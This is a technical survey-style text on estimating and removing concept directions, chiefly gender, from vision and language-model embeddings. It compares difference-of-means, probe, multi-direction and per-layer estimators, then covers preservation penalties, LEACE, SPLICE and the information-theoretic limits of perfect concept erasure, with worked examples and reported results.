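Fel and colleagues compared the directions in an experiment where the correct answer is known. They modeled their data on Waterbirds, a benchmark for classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird was on a land background and every waterbird was on a water background. A classifier could therefore predict the training labels from either the bird or the background.

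The test set contained 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues scored a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, because it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

They computed embeddings of 384 numbers with DINOv2, a vision model they left unchanged. To estimate the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences between the two embeddings. Because both images in a pair show the same bird, most other properties cancel out. They then trained a classifier on the embeddings with a penalty on how much its output depended on the chosen direction.

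Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means as the direction, both for a linear classifier and for a small neural network. It was about 80% with the weights of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images. Accuracy also fell as the direction was tilted further from the difference of means. In another test with an unchanged encoder, seven versions of the penalty all scored above 94% with the difference of means, so the ten-point gap between the directions is more informative than the 90% figure.

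A further test suggests why the probe does worse. For a unit vector v, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the embeddings' component along v and the concept, and let V(v) be the variance of that component. One can then look for the direction that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

With γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the result is the least-squares classifier. With γ = 1, the result is the difference of means. As γ grows, the result turns towards the direction in which the embeddings vary most, whatever causes that variation. In the bird experiment, γ = 0 gave the lowest accuracies, about 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the neural network. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. The network's accuracy was about 1.5 points higher near γ = 1.5 than with the difference of means. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that a probe may find a direction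 in which the embeddings hardly vary, so the classifier can still use the background through directions with more variance when that direction is penalized.

The bird experiment used images, and it penalised the classifier's dependence on a direction rather than the direction's presence in the embedding. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, the 2026 study of inanimate nouns, compared three directions for projecting grammatical gender out of nearly 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns. It used the last layer of several BERT-type models.

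The study reports two scores from 0 to 1. Noun reduction is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that the projection removes. Occupation preservation is the share of the gap within pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" that remains. The study combines the scores by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, and averaging it over all settings.

| Direction | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Combined |
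|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine (a max-margin classifier) | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Linear discriminant analysis uses the same formula as the least-squares classifier. It preserved occupation information best but left more than half of the noun gap, as one would expect if its direction predicts gender well but is not aligned with the gender direction.

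The study's printed formulas for its scores measure the remaining gap along the direction it has just projected out, where every component is zero. Noun reduction would then always be 1 and occupation preservation always 0, so the reported numbers must come from some other calculation, perhaps along a separate gender direction that the text mentions. The ranking of the three directions agrees with the theory and with the bird experiment, but the exact values deserve little weight.

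Algebra and two quite different experiments thus support removing the difference of means. It is a weak detector in the worked example and in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, but that is not a reason against removing it.

### Removing several directions

A concept may not fit into one direction. Two groups have only one difference of means, but the differences among three group means can span a plane. Concepts with many groups, such as religion or nationality, can need more than two directions. Even with two groups, pairs may differ in how they express the concept.

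Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied this for gender in three sets of static embeddings. The first principal component explained about 48% of the variance among the pair differences, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. They removed these components one after another and tracked two measures of bias.

One measure was the average size of neutral words' projections onto a single gender direction. Removing the first component reduced it almost to zero, which is close to guaranteed if that component and the gender direction nearly coincide. The other, the Word Embedding Association Test, compares how similar two groups of words are to masculine and to feminine words. Its score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and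 words tended to lose more of their original nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues found no number of components that was best for every measure and embedding.

More directions did help in an experiment by Fel and colleagues on detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training set, 576 images showed both pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 showed neither. A classifier trained on them without correction reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data.

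The researchers first computed a difference of means from 600 other images with labelled drains. They also built directions without those labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a combination of a few features out of many, to find 120 candidate features that separated the two classes. They gave a language model the X-rays on which each feature was most active, and it scored how likely the feature was to mark something other than the disease. Using the highest-scoring features, the researchers sorted images with the same diagnosis by how strongly they showed these non-disease cues, then paired images that showed them strongly with images that showed them weakly. The average difference over 240 pairs gave the first of these directions, and the principal components of the variation around that average gave the others.

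Eight directions worked better than one, both for these pairs and for pairs made with the drain labels. In several cases, the larger subspaces matched or exceeded training on balanced data. This may be because drains vary in side, position and angle, which a single average cannot capture. The language model may also have found additional cues, such as electrodes and text printed on the image.

The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Fel and colleagues also chose the number of directions using a validation set of the same size. The experiment is a reason to try a subspace, but it does not show that eight directions would work well for other concepts. For word embeddings, the greater distortion found by Kresin and colleagues is a reason to add directions only when they measurably help.

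### A direction for each layer

Every layer of a contextual model has its own embedding space, so a direction estimated at one layer may not work at another. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) estimated a gender direction for BERT's input vectors and each of its 12 layers. They wrote two texts identical except for 11 gendered word pairs, such as "queen" and "king". They ran both texts through BERT and, at each layer, subtracted one text's vectors from the other's at every word position. The first principal component of these differences was the layer's gender direction.

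They tested each direction on 999 gendered words by checking how well a single threshold separated the masculine from the feminine ones. The first component separated them well at every layer. It also stayed similar to the first component of the input vectors, which suggests that much of the gender information passes up through the network along roughly the same direction.

In the middle layers, the second component separated the words about as well as the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues took this to mean that the two carry overlapping information, and removed only the first to avoid losing anything else of value. Overlap is a good reason to use only one component in a detector, but when the goal is to remove gender, it is a reason to remove both. The two components are orthogonal, so projecting out the first leaves the second unchanged, and a probe can still predict gender from it.

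Their procedure reduces this problem by working upwards through the network. It projects the gender direction out of the input vectors, feeds the result to the first layer, estimates a new direction from that layer's output, projects it out, and so on. The new directions were much less similar to the input direction than those estimated separately from the original model. A layer's gender direction therefore depends on what has been removed from earlier layers, so the separate estimates may miss some of the remaining gender information.

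The removal was substantial but incomplete. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small neural networks to classify words as male or female, then gave them gender-neutral words such as "owner" and "bidder". With the original last layer, the network labelled 85.4% of these words as male, and this fell to 71.9% after the removal. An unbiased classifier would label closer to half of them as male.

### What word lists and contexts mix together

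Every estimator depends on the choice of words and sentences. The vectors for "she" and "he" differ because one refers to women and the other to men, but also because the training text describes women and men differently, which is where stereotypes come from. A direction computed from these words contains both the factual difference and the stereotypes, so removing it from "nurse" can also remove correct information when the sentence is about a particular woman.

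Word lists also vary in what they count as gendered. In the test list that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, the feminine words include "brunette" as well as "barmaid" and "baroness", and the masculine words include "adonis" and "charon", both names from Greek myth. Such words add associations with looks or mythology to any measurement or estimate made with them.

In languages with grammatical gender, a direction built from masculine and feminine words can also capture grammatical gender, which is distinct from the gender of people. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, and their articles and adjectives have to agree with them. Penalising this grammatical component could damage the model's grammar. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* describes an earlier remedy for static embeddings,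 which estimates one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, then subtracts from the second its component along the first.

Inanimate nouns do not give a purely grammatical direction either, because writers often associate the moon with softness and the sun with strength. To limit these associations, the study placed each noun in ten short, neutral templates. It compared the resulting direction with one from Wikipedia sentences. The results are mixed, although the study concludes that the templates consistently give the cleaner direction. With the difference of means and no further weighting, templates had the higher combined score in three of the six combinations of language and model, and Wikipedia sentences in the other three. The two scores never differed by more than 0.04.

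Ribeiro and colleagues also found that tighter control does not always help. They made pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberate bug, so that style and variable names could not influence the direction. Directions from these BigCodeBench pairs accurately separated the programs in similar pairs but did not work for choosing among ordinary programs. A direction from artificial templates may likewise fail to match how a concept appears in natural text, so it needs testing on ordinary sentences too.

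The gender lists in all these studies are binary, so a direction built from them runs from masculine to feminine, and a component of zero means only that a word favours neither. If a model represents non-binary people in some other direction, a loss built from "she" and "he" does not detect or remove bias along it. One direction may also not be enough to describe grammatical gender in German, which has three genders, while Spanish and French have two.

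## Protecting the rest of the embedding

Fine-tuning changes weights that all words share, so removing a direction from "nurse" can also alter "hospital", "she" and the rest of what the model encodes about nurses. Context-Debias limits this damage with a preservation term, which compares the fine-tuned model with a frozen copy of the original:

L_reg = Σ_x Σ_{w in x} Σ_i ‖E_i(w, x) − E_i⁰(w, x)‖²

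Here E_i⁰ is the original model's embedding at layer i. The sums run over every sentence x that contains an attribute word, every word w in that sentence and every layer. The full objective is

L = αL_i + βL_reg, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8

Kaneko and Bollegala found these weights by a greedy search over values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tuned on development data from SEAT-6, a test of gender bias in sentence embeddings. They therefore chose the strength of the protection without measuring how much information the model retained.

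### What the two weights mean

Suppose both terms act on a single embedding, which starts at e₀ and can move freely. Training then minimises

α(v·e)² + β‖e − e₀‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero:

2α(v·e)v + 2β(e − e₀) = 0

The embedding therefore changes only along v. Taking the inner product of this equation with v and solving for v·e gives

v·e = β / (β + α‖v‖²) × (v·e₀)

With the published weights and a v of length 1, 80% of the embedding's original component along v remains. A length of 2 leaves 50%, and a length of 10 leaves about 4%. For v = (1, 0) and an original embedding e₀ = (3, 4), training stops at (2.4, 4), where the total loss is 1.44. The loss would be 1.8 if the embedding were left unchanged and 7.2 if the whole component were removed.

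The values 0.2 and 0.8 are thus hard to interpret without knowing the length of v, which is probably well above 1 in BERT. Each layer normalises its vectors so that their 768 entries have a variance of 1, which gives a length of about 28 before the learned factors rescale them. An attribute vector is somewhat shorter because it averages vectors that point in different directions. The number of attribute words also matters because the orthogonality loss is summed over them. If 446 words all had the same unit vector, less than 1% of the component along that vector would remain.

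In this simplified case, the published weights probably remove nearly all of the component along v. But replacing the attribute averages with a single difference of means, rescaled to length 1, and keeping the same α and β would remove only a fifth of the component. The ratio α‖v‖²/β, multiplied by the number of attribute vectors if they are similar, is a better guide to how much is removed than α and β alone.

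### Sentences the term leaves out

In the actual method, the orthogonality term and the preservation term mostly act on different sentences. The preservation term does not cover "The nurse opened the window" because the sentence contains no attribute word. The embedding of "nurse" there is protected only indirectly, because the model computes it with the same weights it uses for sentences that do contain attribute words.

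This choice of sentences keeps "she" and "he" close to their original embeddings, which makes it harder for training to lower the orthogonality loss by moving the attribute vectors instead of the target words. It also covers all the ordinary words that appear near a pronoun across more than 50,000 news sentences.

Words that the preservation term doesn't cover can be distorted more than they would be without it. In the single-layer example e = Wx, with v = (1, 0), "nurse" has the embedding (3, 4). Suppose the input vectors are (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0.5, 0.87) for "hospital", and the preservation term covers only "hospital". Training can bring both losses to zero by moving "nurse" to (0, 4) and leaving "hospital" where it was. The only change to W that does this also moves a third word, with the input (0, 1), by about 1.7 along v. The orthogonality loss alone would not have moved that word,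 because its input is orthogonal to that of "nurse".

Kaneko and Bollegala's rule for excluding sentences, as worded, allows one attribute word alongside one target word, as in "She is a nurse". Such a sentence would count towards both losses, which would pull "nurse" in opposite directions. The stricter rule that Ungless and colleagues used avoids this conflict, but then no training sentence mentions a nurse whose gender is known.

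### Other protections

One alternative is to keep training the model on its original task. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Fatemi, Xing and colleagues, 2021) tested this with RoBERTa, which is trained to predict masked words. They continued that training on Wikipedia sentences that mention stereotyped professions, along with a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. The average score on eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, fell from 86.5 to 80.2. Most of the fall came from two tasks. The score on one of them, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, fell from 64.1 to 38.9.

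The new training text came from a source that RoBERTa had already seen, but it was much narrower than the original training data, at 6.1 GB compared with 160 GB. The original objective protects only the information that the model uses to process the new text, and sentences about professions evidently use too little of it.

Fatemi and colleagues also tried freezing the whole model and training only new input vectors for the professions, starting from random values. This gave a GLUE average of 83.3 and better results on a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution. The method keeps the model's original weights but discards the professions' old vectors.

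Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, adjusted the input vectors of occupation words in GPT-2 until the model gave "he" and "she" similar probabilities. They started from the original vectors and penalized the squared distance from them. Their proof splits the total bias into a part due to the input vectors and a part due to the later layers, and they argue that the first part can be removed without any loss of performance. However, this split does not show how changing the vectors affects other predictions.

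Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 5% in three sizes of GPT-2 but doubled in the medium size, from 18.5 to 36.9. Shared tokens may be one source of damage. "Jeweler" and "entertainer" end in the same token, and any change to it affects other words that contain it. The method also leaves the later layers unchanged, including any gender bias they add from context.

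Another approach is to match the original model's output probabilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original probability of each possible word and q the new one. Suppose the original model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at 0.6, "he" at 0.2 and other words at 0.2. Debiasing should change "she" and "he" to 0.4 each, but this change incurs a penalty of 0.10. Treating "she" and "he" as a single outcome, whose total probability stays at 0.8, avoids the penalty. Even then, the embeddings can still change in any way that does not affect the next word, which may destroy information that a later task needs.

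Adapters are small trainable modules inserted between the layers of a frozen model. Removing them restores the original model exactly, while every other method here needs a saved copy to do this. Adapters can still change the embeddings even though the model's own weights are frozen, because every vector passes through them.

*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) compared several of these methods on sentences with a masked gendered word. In 984 gender-specific sentences, the context determines the gender, so a good model should assign a much higher probability to one gender. In 1,522 gender-neutral sentences, a good model should assign both genders equal probability. Each set has a score out of 100, where higher is better.

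| Model | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 58.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT, Context-Debias | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| BERT, all weights trained on gender-swapped text | 34.1 | 86.4 |
| BERT, adapters trained on gender-swapped text | 34.3 | 80.2 |
| RoBERTa, original | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa, Context-Debias | 53.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa, adapters trained on gender-swapped text | 42.2 | 70.7 |
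| DistilBERT, original | 30.1 | 93.6 |

In BERT, training only adapters lost as much factual gender information as training all the weights on the same kind of text, so the training text seems to matter more than the number of weights trained. Context-Debias kept factual gender information much better, perhaps because its preservation term covers the sentences with gendered words. But in BERT, it did not make the predictions that should be neutral any more neutral.

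The closest evidence on output matching comes from DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT's outputs. It appears far less biased than BERT, mainly because it assigns lower probabilities to gendered words in general. In the gender-specific sentences, its top prediction was a gendered word 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. DistilBERT also has half as many layers, so the effect of imitation can't be separated from the effect of size.

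The gender-specific score measures the absolute gap between the masculine and feminine probabilities, so a model that assigns a high probability to the wrong gender scores as well as one that assigns the same probability to the right one.

### Keeping factual gender

All these protections are meant to keep the model as it was, but they don't distinguish between the gender the model associates with a word such as "nurse" and the gender the text states with a pronoun such as "she". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to find these two kinds of information in different parts of the embedding. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring" and masked the noun, the pronoun or both.

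They measured the stereotype attached to a noun by taking the logarithm of P(he)/P(she) at the masked pronoun with the noun visible, then subtracting the same quantity with the noun also masked. For "nurse", the base version of BERT scores −2.85. If the logarithm is natural, unmasking "nurse" multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 17.

They then trained a probe on the change in the pronoun's embedding when the noun becomes visible. The probe rotates this change into new coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so that the length of the result predicts the stereotype. A second probe uses the same rotation but learns its own weights to predict factual gender from the change in the masked noun's embedding when the pronoun becomes visible. Most weights shrink to nearly zero, leaving 18 to 80 coordinates for the stereotype, depending on the model.

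The full filter sets all of those coordinates to zero. The selective filter keeps any coordinate with a larger weight for factual gender than for the stereotype. The table gives results with the filter at the last layer. The two middle columns show the mean squared gender preference for 104 neutral nouns and for 26 gendered nouns such as "queen". The filter should lower this preference only for the neutral nouns.

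| Model and filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Masked pronouns guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 0.504 | 6.177 | 73.2% |
| BERT-base, full | 0.136 | 2.914 | 63.2% |
| BERT-base, selective | 0.184 | 3.780 | 65.9% |
| BERT-large, none | 0.099 | 1.363 | 79.9% |
| BERT-large, full | 0.051 | 0.701 | 69.0% |
| BERT-large, selective | 0.057 | 1.156 | 75.4% |
| ELECTRA, none | 0.367 | 1.360 | 65.2% |
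| ELECTRA, full | 0.124 | 0.100 | 50.6% |
| ELECTRA, selective | 0.186 | 0.901 | 70.0% |

The selective filter removes slightly less bias but keeps much more factual gender information, especially in ELECTRA. In BERT-base, it recovers only about a quarter of the lost pronoun accuracy. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated the original measurement on BERT-base and judged the bias across these nouns to be small. A few words, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper", account for much of it, so the averages don't represent a typical profession well.

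Limisiewicz and Mareček point out that because their filter keeps factual gender, a classifier could still easily predict a person's gender from the filtered embedding of a CV. The filter therefore suits a chatbot that should use the right pronoun, but not a hiring system that should ignore gender.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, applied the idea to Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They edited the weights of about a third of the layers so that the outputs no longer varied with a stereotype signal, which they estimated from 219 professions. They spared the dimensions most closely tied to factual gender, estimated from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They proved that removing the stereotype signal leaves the factual signal intact if the two occupy orthogonal subspaces and are independent given the embedding. They consider this independence unlikely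 in a real model, which is consistent with their measurements. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the edit removed 99.6% of the stereotype signal's covariance with the embedding, but also 69.4% of the factual gender signal's covariance.

They estimated how strongly each signal influenced the choice between "he" and "she" after the edit. When the edit spared the factual dimensions, the 13-billion-parameter model kept 64% of the factual signal's influence and 49% of the stereotype's. Without sparing them, it kept 49% and 40%. Llama 3 kept 63% and 53% when they were spared, and 47% and 32% when they were not. Much of the apparent gain in factual gender may therefore come from editing less rather than from separating the two signals.

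### Making two concepts orthogonal

*OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes a gender direction and an occupation direction orthogonal to each other instead of deleting gender. It changes embeddings only within the plane that contains both directions, so the other 298 dimensions of a 300-dimensional vector stay the same.

Suppose the two directions are 60° apart. OSCaR holds one fixed and rotates the other by 30°, so that they end up 90° apart. Every other vector in the plane rotates by an amount that depends on its angle from the fixed direction. A vector that starts halfway between the two, at 30°, rotates by 15°. Past the moving direction, the rotation gradually shrinks to zero at 180°. The published description holds gender fixed and rotates occupations, while the experiments do the reverse.

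OSCaR rotates vectors, so none gets shorter, and "she" and "he" remain far apart. It guarantees only that the overall gender and occupation directions are orthogonal, and does not make each occupation neutral. When the gender direction is held fixed, a word at 90° to it turns by 22.5° and acquires a gender component it did not have.

Dev and colleagues tested the method on inference between sentences. To measure stereotypes, they used neutral sentence pairs like those in their earlier work with ELMo. To test factual gender information, they built about 47,000 pairs in which one sentence implies the other ("The lady bought a bagel", "The woman bought a bagel") and as many in which the two contradict each other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

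| Embeddings | Neutral | Implied | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| GloVe, projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| GloVe, repeated projection | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| GloVe, OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, original | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| RoBERTa, projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| RoBERTa, OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |

With GloVe, OSCaR reduced bias about as much as a single projection and kept more information about factual gender. With RoBERTa, projection did not harm that information, and OSCaR's advantage was that it reduced bias more. The researchers applied each method only to RoBERTa's input vectors and then trained all the model's weights on the inference task, which may have restored information about factual gender under every method. The results are therefore little evidence that OSCaR's rotation protects more information than projection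 does in a fully contextual model.

### Stereotypes and facts

A more basic objection to every loss in this section is that a squared inner product cannot distinguish a stereotype from a definition. A model learns to associate both "nurse" and "queen" with women in the same way, from how often words occur together. The distinction comes only from the person who puts "nurse" on one list and "queen" on another.

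Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found that language models do not fully separate gender stereotypes from factual gender. For each kind of prompt, they searched Llama 3.1 and Olmo for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced most of the model's performance. In Llama, the set for guessing gender from stereotypes was also fully sufficient for stating gender from a pronoun. They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped guesses. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but that of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. A benchmark that contains only stereotypes would make this intervention look successful because it would miss the second drop.

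Two concepts can share neurons and still have separate directions, because one neuron can contribute to many directions. The selective filter shows that some separation is possible, at least in smaller models. It uses context rather than a fixed list to distinguish factual gender from stereotype, treating a pronoun in the sentence as evidence of fact and a profession on its own as a stereotype. That rule is still a human decision, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, Veloso and Schütze count a first name as factual evidence of gender, but acknowledge that this can be wrong.

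Dev and colleagues reply that long lists of protected words are the real problem, since nobody can sort an entire vocabulary. They measured how strongly words like "man" and "woman" were associated with other gendered words and with 1,400 first names in GloVe vectors. The original vectors scored about 1.9 on both. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which protects listed words, scored 1.55 on gendered words but 0.82 on names, most of which were not on its lists. OSCaR scored 1.40 on gendered words and 1.54 on names without a protected list. It still needs a short list of occupations, and someone has to choose occupations as the concept that gender should be independent of.

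## How much information removal must cost

Removing a concept can leave the new embedding with less information about the original one as a whole, which matters if nobody knows yet which tasks will use it. It can also leave less information about a particular task, such as predicting a person's occupation. These two losses can differ greatly. Erasing gender from one of 1,024 equally likely embeddings can remove as little as 1 bit out of 10. But if women make up 90% of nurses and 10% of engineers, and the two jobs are equally common, perfect erasure removes more than half of the information about which job a person has.

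Below, X is the original embedding, Z the embedding after removal, A the concept and Y the label that a task has to predict.

### Linear classifiers and equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that removal is complete for linear classifiers, meaning that none can predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average embedding. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function.

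If the groups share one average embedding, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing all the predictions within a group by their average never raises the expected loss, and for a linear classifier, that average is its prediction at the group's average embedding. Since the groups share that embedding, they all get the same prediction. Conversely, suppose a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The gradient with respect to the weights is then zero. This gradient is proportional to the difference between the groups' average embeddings, so those averages must be equal.

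Projecting out the difference of means, d = m₁ − m₀, satisfies the condition, but so do many other transformations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared distance. For two groups it is

r(x) = x − (w·(x − μ))d, with w = C⁻¹d / (d·C⁻¹d)

where μ is the average of all embeddings and C their covariance matrix. The formula combines two directions that compete as candidates for removal. Each embedding moves along the difference of means, and the weights of the least-squares classifier determine how far. Because w·d = 1, the gap between the group averages shrinks from d to zero.

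In the earlier example of correlated entries, the group averages differ by (1, 0), and within each group both entries have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the groups are equally large and μ is zero, w is (1, −0.8). Projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1.25. LEACE turns it into (0.8x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 0.61, because it uses the correlation to estimate the first entry from the second. An orthogonality loss along d pushes towards the projection's result, since it penalises the whole component along d regardless of correlations.

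The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If half of the women have the value −1, the other half have 1, and all men have 0, the two groups have the same average, but squaring the value identifies everyone's gender. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages.

### Keeping what a task needs

The LEACE formula does not depend on any task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition, that the covariance between the embeddings and the task label must stay exactly the same. With two occupations as the task labels, this preserves the difference between their average embeddings while the difference between the genders' averages goes to zero. The method, SPLICE, finds the smallest change that meets both conditions, which is possible unless the two differences are parallel.

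SPLICE does not retain more linear information than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions whichever projection removed the direction. In the example above, (0, x₂) and (0.8x₂, x₂) both contain only x₂. The choice of projection matters when the classifier is regularised or when the layers that take the embedding as input stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model.

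Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case on the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about professions. They estimated the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score, or in its factual gender score, multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
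|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE and LEACE both removed the influence of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more factual influence than LEACE in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised that influence to more than 50% above its original level. Preserving a covariance in the embedding therefore does not keep the model's behavior unchanged. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in middle layers.

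### Gender gaps within an occupation

When the concept and the task are associated, removing the concept can also remove information the task needs. In the earlier example, let the average embeddings for nurses and engineers be m_n and m_e. If gender makes no difference to the average embedding within either occupation, the average for women is 0.9m_n + 0.1m_e and the average for men is 0.1m_n + 0.9m_e. The difference, 0.8(m_n − m_e), is zero only if the two occupations have the same average, and then no linear classifier can tell nurses from engineers.

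The alternative is to introduce gender differences within each occupation. Suppose a score is 1 point higher for nurses than for engineers of the same gender. Women and men can have the same average score only if women score 0.8 points lower than men in the same occupation. A classifier based on this score would be less likely to recognise a female nurse than a male one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when a two-valued concept and a two-valued task are associated, linear erasure over the whole population must either eliminate the linear task signal or leave the concept linearly readable within the task's classes. They applied LEACE to four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and found that the concept leaked within classes in every model. A check on the whole population misses this leakage, and it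 missed more as the association grew stronger.

Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each task class instead. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. However, the overall association between task and concept remains. In the example of nurses and engineers, anyone who can read the occupation from the embedding can still detect gender with an AUROC of 0.9. That may be acceptable if the recipient is supposed to learn the occupation anyway.

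### The limit for any classifier

Hiding a concept from every classifier, including nonlinear ones, requires Z to be statistically independent of A. This requirement limits how much information Z can keep about X. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and H(X|A) is the number still needed once A is known. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X.

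Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show that after perfect erasure

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

The proof starts from an identity:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

This holds because the erasure method computes Z from X alone, so A adds no information about Z once X is known. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X|A).

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite number of possible embeddings, more embeddings than groups, and no embedding that occurs in two groups. The inequality requires only finite entropies and a method that takes X but not A as input. The assumption that groups share no embeddings matters for reaching the limit, because the method can then determine the group from the embedding.

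If 1,024 embeddings are equally likely, half of them feminine and half masculine, specifying one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Knowing the gender leaves 512 candidates, or 9 bits, so at most 9 bits can remain after gender is perfectly erased. Pairing each feminine embedding with a masculine one and replacing both with the number of their pair keeps all 9. Gender can't be inferred from the pair number, but the original can be narrowed down to two candidates.

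Keeping more than 9 bits means leaking some gender information. By the identity above, the leak is at least I(Z;X) − H(X|A), so keeping 9.5 bits leaks at least 0.5. Releasing the original embedding at random half the time and the pair number otherwise achieves this minimum, giving an average of 9.5 bits about the embedding and 0.5 bits about gender. Chowdhury and colleagues also give an upper bound on the necessary leak, which is I(A;X)/H(X) for each bit kept. Here the bound is 0.95 bits. A cruder method that releases the original 95% of the time and nothing otherwise leaks this much.

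If one group has 600 embeddings and the other 424, they cannot be paired exactly, and the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose loses some further information. Random draws can still reach the limit. Each embedding is replaced by a pair, feminine first and masculine second, that contains the original and a random draw from the opposite group. The pair has the same distribution whichever gender the original had, and anyone told that gender can pick out the original.

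These bounds cover only the number of bits, not how usable those bits are. In the example with 1,024 embeddings, any pairing keeps 9 bits. Pairing "actress" with "actor" preserves the profession, but pairing "actress" with a male plumber makes the two professions indistinguishable, so a task that needs the profession fails.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) therefore favours pairs that differ by roughly the difference between the group averages, which would pair "actress" with "actor". The method has to predict each embedding's group. Groups overlap in practice, so some predictions are wrong, and these errors keep the groups' distributions from matching exactly.

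### The limit for a task

A similar argument limits the information about a task label Y. Adding A to what one wants to learn from Z cannot reduce the information, so

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

With perfect erasure, I(Z;A) is zero and the limit is H(Y|A). This limit depends only on the joint distribution of the concept and the task in the population, so it applies to every model and method.

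For the nurses and engineers, Y has 1 bit of entropy. Among women, 90% are nurses and 10% are engineers, and the reverse holds among men. Once gender is known, the remaining entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

so at most 0.47 of the 1 bit about occupation survives.

Even this is too optimistic here. If Z is independent of gender, a classifier that uses Z must label the same share of women and men as nurses, although 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. Any common share gives an average error of at least 40%, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

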